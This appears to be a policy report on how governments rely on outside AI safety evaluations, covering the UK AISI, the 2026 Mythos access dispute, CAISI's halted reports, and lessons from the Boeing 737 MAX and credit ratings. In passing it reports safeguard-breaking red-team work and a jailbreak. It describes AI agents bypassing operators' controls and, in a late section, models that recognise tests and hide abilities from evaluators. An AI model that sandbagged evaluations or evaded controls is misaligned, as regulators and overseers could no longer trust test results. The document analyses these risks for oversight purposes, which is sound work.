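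The network's guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), has a similar limit. It takes an evaluator through choosing a benchmark, drawing out a model's full abilities, running the test and finding errors in the code. It doesn't cover attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, a model's behavioral tendencies, studies of how much a model helps a novice, or the interpretation of results.

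The guide is a useful introduction for evaluators who are starting out with existing tests. An official judging a developer's claim that its model is below a danger threshold would get good advice from it on whether the developer tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, but very little on whether the safeguards would hold or what the score means for the public. The network plans to give particular attention to agents next.

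### AISI as a supplier to other governments

Of the ten members, the UK's AISI probably supplies the most information about frontier models. Other governments can read what it publishes, and they may benefit from its testing even if they never read the results. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes how AISI's red team broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The team passes such findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems. When a fix works, it can protect users outside Britain too.

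Early access makes AISI's findings hard to replace. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but did not release it to the public because it might be used to find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. AISI was the only government body outside the US that could test it. AISI published its findings within six days of the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. Those findings were the closest that governments without access could get to an independent check.

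Tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download, could also help a cybersecurity agency in any country estimate how long it has to prepare for new AI hacking abilities. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If AISI reports that a closed model can break into a certain kind of network, an open model may be able to do the same within about half a year, and its developer won't be able to withdraw it.

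Other governments don't see all of AISI's research, much of which it shares only with certain agencies and companies. The UK also chose the questions that AISI's published work addresses. A government worried about attacks on its own electricity grid, or about fraud in a language that few Britons speak, can ask AISI for help but can't direct its staff.

AISI has also given advice in person. Jade Leung, then its chief technology officer, met government leaders in Australia in 2025, and Australia opened its own centre the following year. The visit may have helped, but Australia was already running tests in the network's exercises.

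### Agreements between two countries

Governments also make agreements in pairs, usually with cautious wording. The UK and the US signed one of the earliest in April 2024. They intended to run at least one joint test on a publicly available model and to explore staff exchanges.

The two institutes carried out the joint testing they had promised. Their November 2024 pilot with Singapore used Llama 3.1, which anyone can download. Late that year they also jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, which went further than the public promise. It is unclear whether any staff exchanges followed. Since then the US has been less active in the network's tests. It only commented on the cybersecurity analysis in the language exercise, and it did not take part in the agent exercise.

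Staff exchanges would be more useful than most other promises in these agreements. A visitor who spends six months in AISI's red team would learn things that testers rarely write down, such as when to suspect that a strange result is a software fault. But the visitor's own office might lose a tenth of its specialists for those six months, and the vetting rules that limit AISI's foreign recruitment could also limit visitors.

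The UK and Norway signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026) on 12 November 2026. It lists cooperation between AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, among several areas that ministers "committed to explore". The two bodies would share good practice in security and testing, and exchange knowledge of what advanced models can do. The statement creates no legal obligations and depends on available resources. It sets no date, budget or number of staff, and it doesn't promise Norway access to unreleased models or to AISI's private findings.

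Norway could still gain from the cooperation. Because Norway doesn't belong to the network, direct contact with AISI may be its best way to hear about a dangerous model early. The first signs that the cooperation is working would be a joint test, a named contact at each institute or a Norwegian official on a placement in London.

The UK has a similar arrangement with Canada. In the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, the two governments said they intended to work together on AI safety, including through their institutes. Both institutes later took part in the language and agent exercises, but the network could have brought them together without this statement.

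### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026, three days before the Norwegian statement, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 government leaders, company heads and researchers, in Paris and online. The result was the Paris call for AI safety and security. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) gives the list of signatories from the Canadian prime minister's office:

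| Group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
| Other organisations | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI |

The companies promised to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warning of problems and shut systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Tests should cover malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory would collect the non-sensitive results (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026).

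The call seems to be a political pledge without legal force. Libnanews noted that the French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or penalties, and BetaKit thought it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The pledge matters most to governments without the EU's legal powers over developers, because a developer's promise may be their only means of access.

Google, Meta, the US and China hadn't signed. Neither had the UK or Japan, although their prime ministers took part in the meeting. Only two of the network's ten members, Canada and France, had signed under their own names. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered AISI's expertise, and he plans to take up AI during the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Sanae Takaichi of Japan supported closer cooperation on assessing risks but said that countries could monitor models in different ways.

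How much the call adds will depend on who runs the tests. If developers choose AISI and a few private companies they already work with, other governments will get only a directory of results. Letting the French and Canadian institutes run tests too could give them experience with frontier models that the joint exercises did not provide.

### Skills or only results?

Institutes without early access have gained some skills from the network. Their staff have translated tasks, checked automated judges, read records of agents' behaviour and, in several cases, run tests themselves. This experience leaves them much better prepared to question a developer's report. They have had less chance to learn how to test an unfamiliar model in the short time before its release, or how to negotiate with a developer over switching off the model's safeguards.

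Open-weight models could fill part of this gap. An institute can download one, remove its safeguards and test it for as long as it likes without asking permission. If the best of these models are only four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, staff can use them to practise on near-frontier hacking abilities. The institute would still need enough computing power. AISI's comparison covered only hacking, so open-weight models may be further behind in abilities that pose other risks.

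Joint exercises can teach skills, but only to institutes that do the relevant part of the work. An institute that only annotates answers in its own language learns only how to annotate, and its government receives a report about models that others chose. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the exercise. This would make the exercise slower and more expensive, but more people would be able to run the next one.

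### Why not leave it to the UK?

The other members have a reason to let AISI do the testing. Suppose testing a new model costs £2 million, and a published result is worth £3 million to the UK and £1 million to each of the nine other members. The UK gains by running the test even if nobody else contributes, so the others can benefit without paying.

Now suppose a second, independent test would be worth another £300,000 to each member. Together the ten would gain £3 million, more than the test costs, but no member would gain enough to pay for it alone. Without an agreement to share the cost, AISI would run the only test and nobody would check its result. The sums are invented, but the same problem arises whenever a result is free to everyone and expensive to produce.

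In practice, members haven't left everything to the UK. Singapore has helped lead all three exercises, and Australia has opened its own centre. A government that does some testing develops staff who can advise it on other matters, and it can study risks that AISI has no reason to prioritize. AISI also keeps some findings private, so other governments can't be sure of seeing the results they need, which gives them another reason to invest.

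Other institutes may also have tested so few unreleased models simply because developers didn't let them. No other government outside the US could have tested Mythos, however much it was willing to pay. Outsiders can't tell whether an institute is saving money or can't get access, but this should become easier if the companies that signed the Paris call open their models to more institutes.

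## What happens when outside access or publication is withdrawn?

A government that uses another body's assessments usually has no right to keep receiving them. In 2026, European agencies spent months trying to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and the US office, CAISI, largely stopped publishing its model assessments. Neither interruption was related to the quality of the testing.

### Who can stop an assessment?

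Several people have to cooperate before a relying authority can read an assessment, and any of them can stop it.

| Who can stop it | How | What the relying authority loses |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Refuses access, offers only an older version, or takes the model offline | Any outside test of the model |
| The developer's home government | Bans foreign access, or asks the developer to limit a release | Tests by foreign institutes |
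| The source assessor's superiors | Stop publication or classify the results | The report, although testing may continue |
| Whoever sets the assessor's remit | Drops a subject or gives it to another agency | Future reports on that subject |

An authority that relies on outside reports may not learn that someone has intervened, because a missing report looks the same whether a minister blocked it, the developer refused access or the testers were busy with something else.

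### The Mythos dispute

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it gave access to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations, which it didn't name. The British AI minister confirmed that AISI had tested the model. POLITICO asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about their access. Only Germany's BSI said it was talking to Anthropic, and it hadn't been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Antena 3's *Mythos, AI-ul capabil de atacuri cibernetice la scară largă* reported that a spokesman for the Dutch agency said the real impact of the vulnerabilities Mythos had found was hard to verify without technical details.

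Reports of what happened in May rely partly on unnamed sources. TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission was sending officials to San Francisco to seek access for European companies. It also reported that the White House had rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to several dozen more organisations. If so, the US government was already controlling access to the model without having issued a public order. Late that month Anthropic proposed giving access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Months of argument followed over what kind of access ENISA would get, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

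On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is a version with extra safeguards for public use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. Its statement mentions no exception for allied governments' testers.

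Anthropic said the government gave no specific details of its security concern in writing. The company believed that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that Amazon had found it. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Fable became unavailable even though AISI, the US government and private testers had together spent thousands of hours before the launch attacking its safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly.

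Some organisations kept access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names the companies Dragos and Cisco among them and reports that ENISA was cut off. Bloomberg's later account suggests that ENISA was still negotiating in June, so it may not yet have had working access.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted its export controls. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirming that exports no longer needed a licence. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols and releases for future models too. The government may therefore influence who gets the next model without issuing another order.

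ENISA finally got access to Mythos 5 in September. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed on September 10 that the agency was testing it, but the Commission said ENISA would not get the latest version, Mythos 5.1. One unnamed person told Bloomberg that AISI hadn't received that version either. If that is true, even the institute with the best access outside the US can lose access to the newest models.

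The export ban explains only part of the delay. It lasted 18 days, but ENISA waited about 15 weeks from Anthropic's offer, including ten weeks after the ban ended. Bloomberg reported that foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained unresolved after the US eased its restrictions, but did not say who was responsible. Anthropic and the Commission may have disagreed about terms, the White House may have applied pressure, or both. An EU official told AFP anonymously that the problem could arise again, The New Indian Express reported.

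The risk extends beyond Anthropic, whose relations with the administration were already poor. In June the White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, and OpenAI postponed the full launch. Both companies' models eventually reached the public, but a foreign institute that had planned its tests around either release would have had to rearrange them at short notice.

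### CAISI's missing reports

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, and that developers often gave its testers models with safeguards removed or reduced.

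Later that month the Commerce Department removed the details of the new agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reported. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by the Hindustan Times, cites unnamed people who said White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order. The agreements may well have remained in force. The text of the announcement is still available because a press-release service had copied it.

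President Trump signed the executive order on 2 June, directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share those assessments with developers and researchers.

About a week later the Journal reported that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order, though it could continue testing. This account also came from unnamed sources. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, saying that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

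On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, responded to the reports in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy. Budd (2026) supported a role for the NSA but asked the two men to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

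CAISI has since published some work, including a joint assessment with AISI, released on 23 July, of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot had released the model a week earlier and planned to make it downloadable by 27 July. Other governments therefore had up to four days to read the findings before anyone could run the model privately. The institutes found that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks if someone directed it and gave it initial access. It produced no complete exploits in one set of 41 tasks, while leading American models produced 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

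In October, CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, helped write ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Scale AI also published a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the center, along with results for about 30 models. But the regular assessments had still not resumed in November, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a summary of press reporting. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not published it by September.

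Foreign governments probably lost less information about American models than the halt suggests. Budd's letter cites two CAISI evaluations, both of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A third, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, found that this model was the most capable from China at its release but still behind the leading American ones. Outsiders may never have seen most of the 40 or more evaluations CAISI had completed.

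CAISI's reports on Chinese models were useful, though. A ministry deciding whether its staff could use DeepSeek could read CAISI's findings on the model's security instead of testing it. The Kimi K3 assessment suggests that such reports may continue, but foreign governments can no longer count on them. These governments have also lost a regular second opinion to compare with AISI's work.

Close allies might still receive classified results through intelligence channels, but their regulators would have trouble using them. A regulator normally has to give a company reasons for restricting its product and be ready to defend those reasons in court, which is hard to do if it isn't allowed to quote the report that supports them.

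### A change of remit

An institute can also keep publishing but stop covering a subject that another government needs. When the British government turned its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute in 2025, it gave the institute a national security remit and dropped bias, copyright and freedom of speech from its focus, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push*. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, criticised the change. The institute later recruited specialists in criminal uses of AI.

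Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that the US institute's original work included developing standards for the transparency, robustness and reliability of models. Its new remit in June 2025 kept voluntary testing agreements with developers and concentrated on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. The remit also included looking for hidden flaws and foreign influence in rival countries' models. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* adds that CAISI should guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A European regulator that relies on CAISI therefore depends on an office whose duties include opposing some European regulation.

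How much these changes matter depends on who uses the reports. AISI still researches all or most of the four kinds of risk that the EU AI Office's safety unit covers, so its new remit has little effect on the unit. The changes matter more to national authorities in the EU, which supervise products such as recruitment software. Bias is a central concern for those products, and AISI no longer gives it much attention.

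CAISI's 2025 list fits the safety unit's needs less well because it doesn't name loss of control or manipulation by American models. But the list wasn't a strict limit, since the October guidance on AI agents deals with loss of control. The remit also made CAISI the lead for unclassified evaluations, and a year later the president assigned the new classified process to other agencies. CAISI may therefore have less to publish, even if nobody forbids it from publishing.

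A change in an institute's remit is harder to notice than a ban on access. AISI stopped working on bias without withdrawing any report that another government was waiting for. An authority that relies on outside research could protect itself by listing the subjects it needs and checking each year whether its sources still cover them.

### Can a large market compel access?

Since August 2026, the EU has had legal powers to demand access to models, so it no longer has to rely on developers' goodwill alone. Developers with European customers have good reason to comply.

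The AI Office has begun to use these powers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office wrote to both companies about incidents in which their models had hacked outside organisations. The office had decided that the documents the companies supplied voluntarily were insufficient, and without legal powers it could only have asked again.

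ENISA's access to Mythos is weaker evidence that the powers work. It came 39 days after they took effect, so the threat of a legal demand may have helped. But Anthropic had made its offer in May, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with the company. The EU also failed to get access to Mythos 5.1 while the powers were in force.

A developer can weaken the AI Office's powers by keeping a model out of the EU, because the EU AI Act mainly covers models on the EU market. Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion sells a model there and then refuses to let the AI Office evaluate it. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €1.2 billion. If the developer instead delayed the European launch by six months, at €100 million a month in lost sales, it would lose €600 million and might owe no fine. Few companies would give up European sales just to avoid an evaluation, but a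 developer that already has safety or political reasons to delay might.

The Commission's threat to restrict a model is also weak when the EU is complaining that it can't get the model. In the spring, French ministers wanted European banks and companies to have Mythos so that these firms could find the security flaws in their own networks before attackers did. Banning Mythos from the EU would have left those flaws in place.

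Lawyers and politicians also disagree about what the Act covers before a model goes on sale. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, argue that the current rules don't apply to research, testing and development. The Commission says it can act from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Even if the Commission is right, it would struggle to demand access to an unreleased model that had caused no incident.

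A ban by the developer's home government is harder to overcome. The Commission's powers weren't yet in force during the June ban. If Washington issued the same order today, Anthropic couldn't obey a European demand for access without breaking American law. Inviting European officials to test the model in San Francisco wouldn't help, since the order would also cover foreign nationals inside the United States. The Commission could still demand documents, unless Washington restricted those too. It could also try to fine Anthropic, but a fine wouldn't lift the American order.

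An EU official told AFP that the bloc might think twice before using its full powers against American companies, because Europe depends on American technology. Benifei wants Europe to build its own chips, cloud services and publicly funded AI research centre. Those would eventually reduce the dependence, but they wouldn't help anyone test models this year.

An office with access still needs people to use it. AISI could report on Mythos within days because it already had early access, staff and tests. An office that starts recruiting testers when access arrives could still be recruiting when the developer releases the next version. The EU safety unit has about 40 staff, who also cover three other kinds of risk, and Benifei thinks the AI Office's staffing is nowhere near enough.

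The power to demand access is therefore most useful when a model is already on sale in the EU, the developer's own government doesn't object, and trained testers are available. In those cases, it gives the EU much stronger leverage than the UK has under its voluntary arrangements. It would have done much less to help the EU get access to Mythos in April.

### What can a small state do?

A small state can't put much pressure on a developer by threatening to close its market. It can ask a foreign institute for help, as Norway has done with AISI, but AISI can't warn Norway about a model it hasn't seen. Agreements with several institutes don't solve this if all of them need permission from the same developer and the same government, because they could all lose access at once.

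Open-weight models are the most secure source of practice, because nobody can take back a copy that an office has downloaded. UK AISI reported in July that even it planned to wait for the public release of Kimi K3's weights before running its usual open-weight tests. But open-weight models lag behind the leading closed ones, so testing them won't show a small state what a newly announced closed model can do.

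A cybersecurity agency may also need the findings more than the model. When Anthropic refuses access to Mythos, the agency can ask Anthropic and the makers of affected software which products have new vulnerabilities and when fixes will arrive. Microsoft and Apple were among the first companies with access to Mythos, and their customers everywhere benefit when the companies fix their products. The BSI said its conversations with Anthropic gave it meaningful insight into how the model worked, even though it couldn't test it. Such briefings depend on the developer's goodwill, and an agency can't verify what it is told.

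Some precautions take little effort. A ministry can save copies of the reports it relies on, including the methods, in case they disappear from a website as CAISI's announcement did. It can also ask partner institutes to tell it when they lose access to a model or stop covering a subject. Institutes may not be free to share the reason, but the ministry can start looking for another source once it knows the reports have stopped.

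The ministry should also decide in advance what it will do when reports stop. Suppose it let hospitals use one version of a model because of an AISI assessment, and the developer then releases a new version that AISI can't test. The ministry could keep the hospitals on the old version for as long as the developer supports it, allow the new one only for low-risk work such as drafting letters, or ask the developer for its own test results.

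## What happens when an outside assessment is wrong, narrow or not independent?

A government will notice if outside reports stop arriving, but it may not notice if one is wrong, and every authority that relies on that report may then make the same mistake. This happened to aviation regulators with the Boeing 737 MAX and to financial regulators with credit ratings.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the 737 MAX, a passenger jet, in March 2017. Two of the jets crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights a sensor gave a false reading of the aircraft's angle to the airflow, and flight control software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

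US law lets the FAA delegate certification work, and the FAA had authorised a unit of Boeing's own engineers to approve parts of the 737 MAX design on its behalf. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the plane's flight controls.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the project's certification plans and handed over more as the project went on. The FAA first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review but later delegated those too.

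The FAA office responsible for Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's unit had about 1,500. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and some were new engineers with little certification experience. These technical staff had to check the work the FAA had kept and supervise the work it had delegated.

Meanwhile, Boeing changed MCAS. It had designed the software for high-speed turns, then extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive. Boeing didn't update the certification plans to describe the change, and it spread the description of MCAS across several documents. Some FAA staff may have heard about the software in briefings, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that staff could not have learned from the documents alone which signals it used or how far it could move the aircraft's controls.

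Boeing's safety case also relied on pilots to correct a malfunction quickly. FAA guidance assumed a reaction time of three seconds, a decades-old figure. An airline pilot facing several unexpected alarms may not react that quickly, even if a test pilot who knows which fault is coming can. Pilots were also unlikely to recognise an MCAS fault because the description of the software had been removed from the draft operating manual before the aircraft entered service.

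The review team believed that the FAA would probably have secured a safer design if it had been more involved with MCAS. Most aviation authorities use delegation, and the team said that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator supervises it properly. But it found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA. Those engineers also had to try to resolve problems within Boeing before involving the FAA's experts.

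### How Europe relied on the American certificate

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved the first version of the MAX in the same month as the FAA. It approved a second version in October 2018, the month of the first crash.

EASA had done some checking of its own, concentrating under an EU-US agreement on the main novelties, difficult compliance questions, and differences between European and American rules. It therefore looked closely at the new engines, the cockpit displays and the electronic control of the wing spoilers. But its choice of what to examine depended on what others had told it, and according to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), nobody had adequately pointed out to the agency that MCAS was either new or critical.

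EASA still followed the FAA closely after the first 737 MAX crash. When the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual in November 2018, EASA endorsed the order the same day. It acted on its own after the second crash, grounding the plane on 12 March 2019, one day after China and one day before the FAA.

EASA then spent more than 20 months on its own review, which covered the whole flight control system. It found that damage to a single bundle of wires could move the stabiliser, the tail surface that helps set the aircraft's pitch, without a command from the pilots. Boeing had to separate the wires before the MAX could fly again in Europe. EASA had missed the fault in its first review, even though that review included the wiring rules.

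EASA's pilots also tested several failure scenarios in a simulator. Some of their results differed from those in Boeing's documents, but the pilots found no new unsafe condition. Tests of another set of failures did not support the use of certain high-precision navigation procedures, so EASA banned the MAX from using them. The agency concluded that the weaknesses in Boeing's work on MCAS were not an isolated case.

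Even in this review, EASA relied partly on other authorities' tests for one type of failure because the pandemic limited its access to Boeing's simulator.

EASA's director, Patrick Ky, expected the crashes to change relations between regulators, and said in AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA EASA Relationship* (2019) that foreign authorities would very probably want a second opinion. In January 2021, he told the European Parliament that EASA had stopped reducing its involvement in FAA-approved projects and would build its own safety assessments. Bloomberg's *Europe pledges full scrutiny of US jets as Max sign off nears* reported that the change would also apply to aircraft developed in Canada and Brazil.

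Two members of the US Congress worried that EASA would break the agreement. The FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, replied that a foreign authority could always look harder at an American aircraft, but that there was a limit to what it could "reasonably insist on". AIN's *Dickson* (2021) also reports that he defended the agencies' reliance on each other's work, saying the agreement had steadily reduced duplication since 2011 and so let both concentrate on new technology and higher risks.

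Trust has since recovered, at least in public. Ky's successor, Florian Guillermet, told Hepher and Plucinska of Reuters in March 2026 that the two agencies were working as "trustful partners" and that he had no indication the FAA was neglecting its duties.

### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. American regulators gave some of these opinions legal effect. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings to decide how much capital securities firms had to hold.

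Under that rule, a firm adding up its capital had to deduct a percentage of the value of each security it held, in case the price fell. The deduction for most ordinary bonds was 2% to 9% if at least two recognised agencies had rated them highly, and normally 15% if not (SEC, 2014). A firm with $100 million of highly rated bonds could therefore count $91 million to $98 million towards its capital, but normally only $85 million if the bonds lacked those ratings. This made highly rated bonds cheaper to hold, even for a firm that doubted the ratings.

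From 2000 to 2007, Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion in securities backed by home loans, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. It also rated $736 billion in more complicated products, many of which held these securities. Most securities backed by riskier mortgages had investment-grade ratings, meaning that at least one agency considered them fairly safe.

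Companies that issued debt paid for their own credit ratings. Those payments approached $5 billion in 2006, according to Brookings' *Credit Rating Agencies in the Crosshairs*. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that annual revenue at the three largest agencies rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007. Most of the growth came from rating complex products. The subcommittee concluded that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had let Wall Street influence their analysis for the sake of revenue.

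The SEC's rule required two ratings, but a second rating is a poor check on one agency's mistake if both agencies are paid by the same kind of client and could lose business by being strict.

Mortgage defaults rose sharply from 2006, and many of the ratings proved wrong. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, later told the crisis inquiry that many regulators, including the SEC, had assumed that securities with the top rating would stay easy to sell, and that "such reliance was mistaken". Rusch reports in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report* that the inquiry's majority called the rating agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". Four commissioners dissented from the report.

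### What US law removed

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required every federal agency to find the rules that made reliance on credit ratings mandatory and replace the references to ratings with another standard. Investors could still use ratings. The work took more than a decade and included the SEC's *Removal of References to Credit Ratings From Regulation M* (2023).

For the capital rule, the SEC let firms judge credit risk themselves. A firm can take the smaller deduction if it has written procedures for assessing a security and concludes that the risk is minimal. It must then keep monitoring the security. A firm that doesn't want to do the analysis can take the larger deduction, usually 15%.

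One commenter told the SEC that the new approach created a conflict of interest and would burden small firms most. Firms gain from a favourable judgement, and one could deduct 9% for a bond and another 15% for the same one. Another commenter wanted firms that produced their own ratings to compare them with an outside benchmark. The SEC accepted that outside ratings could still help to show whether firms had become too lenient.

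The reform therefore moved the judgement from agencies with a conflict of interest to firms that have a conflict of their own. But the larger deduction is a useful safeguard, because a firm that can't justify a favourable judgement has to hold more capital. Similarly, if an AI regulator's staff can't tell whether a reassuring test result is sound, the regulator could require stronger safeguards until somebody provides better evidence.

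### How much does a second reviewer add?

Suppose each of two reviewers has probability *p* of missing a dangerous ability in a model. If their errors are independent, both miss it with probability *p* × *p*. If their errors have correlation *r*, the probability is:

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

The second term is the extra chance that both reviewers fail. It is zero when their errors are unrelated and largest when they always fail together. With *p* = 0.2, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 0.16 × *r*.

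| Second reviewer | Chance that the second misses the hazard | Correlation with the first | Chance that both miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good and independent | 20% | 0 | 4% |
| Equally good, with similar methods | 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| Copies the first | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| Much weaker but independent | 50% | 0 | 10% |

If each reviewer has a 20% chance of missing a problem, the chance that two independent reviewers both miss it is 4%. The chance stays at 20% if the other reviewers copy the first, however many there are. A government that sees ten national approvals of a model should therefore ask how many of the ten offices tested it themselves.

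The last row implies that a reviewer that misses half of all hazards but makes unrelated errors adds more protection than a good reviewer whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first reviewer's. This assumes that decision-makers act on a warning from either reviewer. It also leaves out false alarms, which a weak reviewer may raise more often.

Governments can rarely measure *r*, because nobody has a list of the hazards that every reviewer missed. But they can look for causes of correlated errors, such as shared data, methods and sources of income. EASA did more than copy the FAA's work on the MAX, but both agencies depended on documents that described MCAS badly.

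### Shared weaknesses in AI tests

AI evaluators are prone to making the same mistakes because there are few of them, they often come from the same employers, and many use the same public benchmarks and free software. If a program scores a harmful answer as safe, as the automated judge in the international network's language exercise sometimes did, every institute that uses the program without checking its scores will get the same wrong result.

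Models that recognise tests create a harder problem. A model that hides an ability whenever a task looks artificial will probably hide it from every institute whose tasks look artificial in the same way. Five reassuring results would then provide little more evidence than one. A sixth institute could add more by using realistic tasks or examining the model's internal workings than by repeating the usual tests more carefully.

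A test can also be accurate but too narrow. If no institute has tested a model against the old software that runs a country's water supply, or in the languages its people speak, even skilled institutes will miss a weakness there.

The 737 MAX shows how a narrow assessment can become misleading as a product develops. American rules let Boeing reassess only the parts of the 737 it had changed and the areas those changes affected. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this approach worked for separate changes but not for their combined effects. Boeing had also reused assumptions from an earlier aircraft without checking them well enough.

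AI developers may be tempted to test each change to a model separately without retesting the whole system. Suppose a developer improves a model's programming skills and separately gives it access to email. Each change passes its own test, but nobody checks whether the model can now write malicious software and send it to thousands of people. An authority that relies on an outside assessment should therefore ask when somebody last tested the whole system, and which results the developer has carried over from an older model.

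When one contractor builds the test environment for several companies, it can repeat the same mistake for each of them, and their reports will still look like separate evidence. A set of misconfigured tests in 2026 involved a single contractor and several developers. A government comparing reports should find out who built the tests as well as who signed the results.

### Who controls the evaluator?

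A competent evaluator can still depend on the company it is judging. To see how far, it helps to ask who pays the evaluator, who chooses it, who limits what it can examine, and who approves what it publishes.

Payment is the most familiar problem. A private evaluator that earns most of its income from three AI developers has good reason to keep all three as clients. Without falsifying a result, it could accept a shorter test or describe a worrying finding more gently. Government funding removes this commercial pressure, but an institute that relies on a developer's goodwill for early access may still hesitate to offend that developer.

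The choice of evaluator can matter even if every candidate is honest. Suppose three independent evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If the developer has to publish all three reports, the chance that none of them mentions the danger is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If it can publish only the most reassuring report, the chance that the published report misses the danger is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, compared with 20% if it had commissioned one evaluator and had to publish the result.

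A developer can prevent selective reporting by agreeing, before testing begins, to publish every result. A regulator could also choose the evaluator, or require developers to declare every evaluation they commissioned, including those they stopped early.

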